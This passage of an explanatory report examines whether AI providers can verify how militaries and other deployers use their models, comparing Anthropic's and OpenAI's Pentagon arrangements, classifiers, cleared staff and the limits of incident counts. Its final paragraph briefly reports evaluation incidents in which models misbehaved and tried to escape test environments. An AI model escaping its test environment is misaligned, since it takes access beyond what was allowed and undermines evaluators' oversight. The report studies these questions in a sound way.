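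The published figures don't show whether human review was meaningful. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Bloomberg that faster targeting could reduce human decisions to a "rubber stamp". But that figure is the interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. Each target could have had hours of review if 200 officers shared the work, but only a few minutes if five did. An investigator would need the Pentagon's approval logs and duty rosters, which Anthropic does not have.

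### Checking classified use

Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no technical means of shutting them down, once the Pentagon has deployed them, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April. The company said the Pentagon can test the models before deployment. Anthropic's contract could therefore prohibit a use that the company could not detect.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement, in which its models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety systems, and staff with security clearance are involved. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating its own classifiers. According to Fortune (2026), the Defense Department insisted on the right to use AI for any lawful purpose and refused further limits from Anthropic.

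| Who checks | Means described | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contract terms, with no view of use after deployment | Whether anyone follows the terms |
| OpenAI | Its own classifiers in a cloud-only system, and cleared staff | What an officer does with an answer |
| Defense Department | Tests before deployment, and its own legal and oversight rules | For outsiders, whether the rules worked in a particular case |

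OpenAI's arrangement should reveal more than Anthropic's if it works as described, but so far the evidence that it does is OpenAI's own description. A classifier might flag a request to choose and attack targets without approval. But as in civilian hiring, it could not show whether an officer studied a ranked list of targets or approved it at a glance. The value of the cleared staff depends on whether they can see particular operations or only the software.

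The government's case against Anthropic suggests why providers find it hard to get more access. According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by switching Claude off or sending harmful updates. Anthropic swore that it had no back door and that its staff could not log into the department's systems. Its inability to check on the customer therefore helped its defence in that dispute.

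A senior Pentagon official alleged that Palantir had reported Anthropic for asking whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputes this and says it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners, according to Fortune (2026).

Seeing how the military uses a model does not require the power to switch it off. An inspector with security clearance, independent of both the provider and the commanders, could compare a random sample of strikes with the approval logs and rosters, and tell the provider only whether the required review took place. The government said it feared Anthropic having control over operations. This arrangement would not give Anthropic that control, though the department would still have to agree to let the inspector in.

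### Why case reports give no rate of non-compliance

The number of known failures depends on how many deployers break the rules and how often anyone finds out. Suppose a provider has 2,000 deployers. If 10 per cent of them lack a required safeguard and outsiders discover 2 per cent of the violations, the public hears of four cases. The number is the same if 1 per cent lack the safeguard and outsiders discover 20 per cent of the violations. The provider would need to respond very differently in each situation, but it could not tell from the four reports which one it was in.

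Some failures are also easier to discover than others. A consumer group could buy FoloToy's bear in a shop, prosecutors could follow the records of TD Bank's unmonitored transfers, and AI Dungeon's stories were shocking enough to recognise on sight. When an employer quietly lets a model reject applicants, outsiders have no product to buy, no records to follow and no output that is obviously wrong.

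Disclosure dates can also mislead readers about when failures happened. Anthropic's four incidents took place over several months from January 2026, but all became public between July and September, after OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. A chart of such reports by month would show a sudden rise in failures that summer, though much of the rise would be due to the search.

The evaluation incidents do have totals (AISI counted 10 bad runs in 122), but these measure how often models misbehaved in a particular test. Estimating how often evaluators leave a test environment open by mistake would require inspecting a random sample of environments, including those that no model tried to escape.
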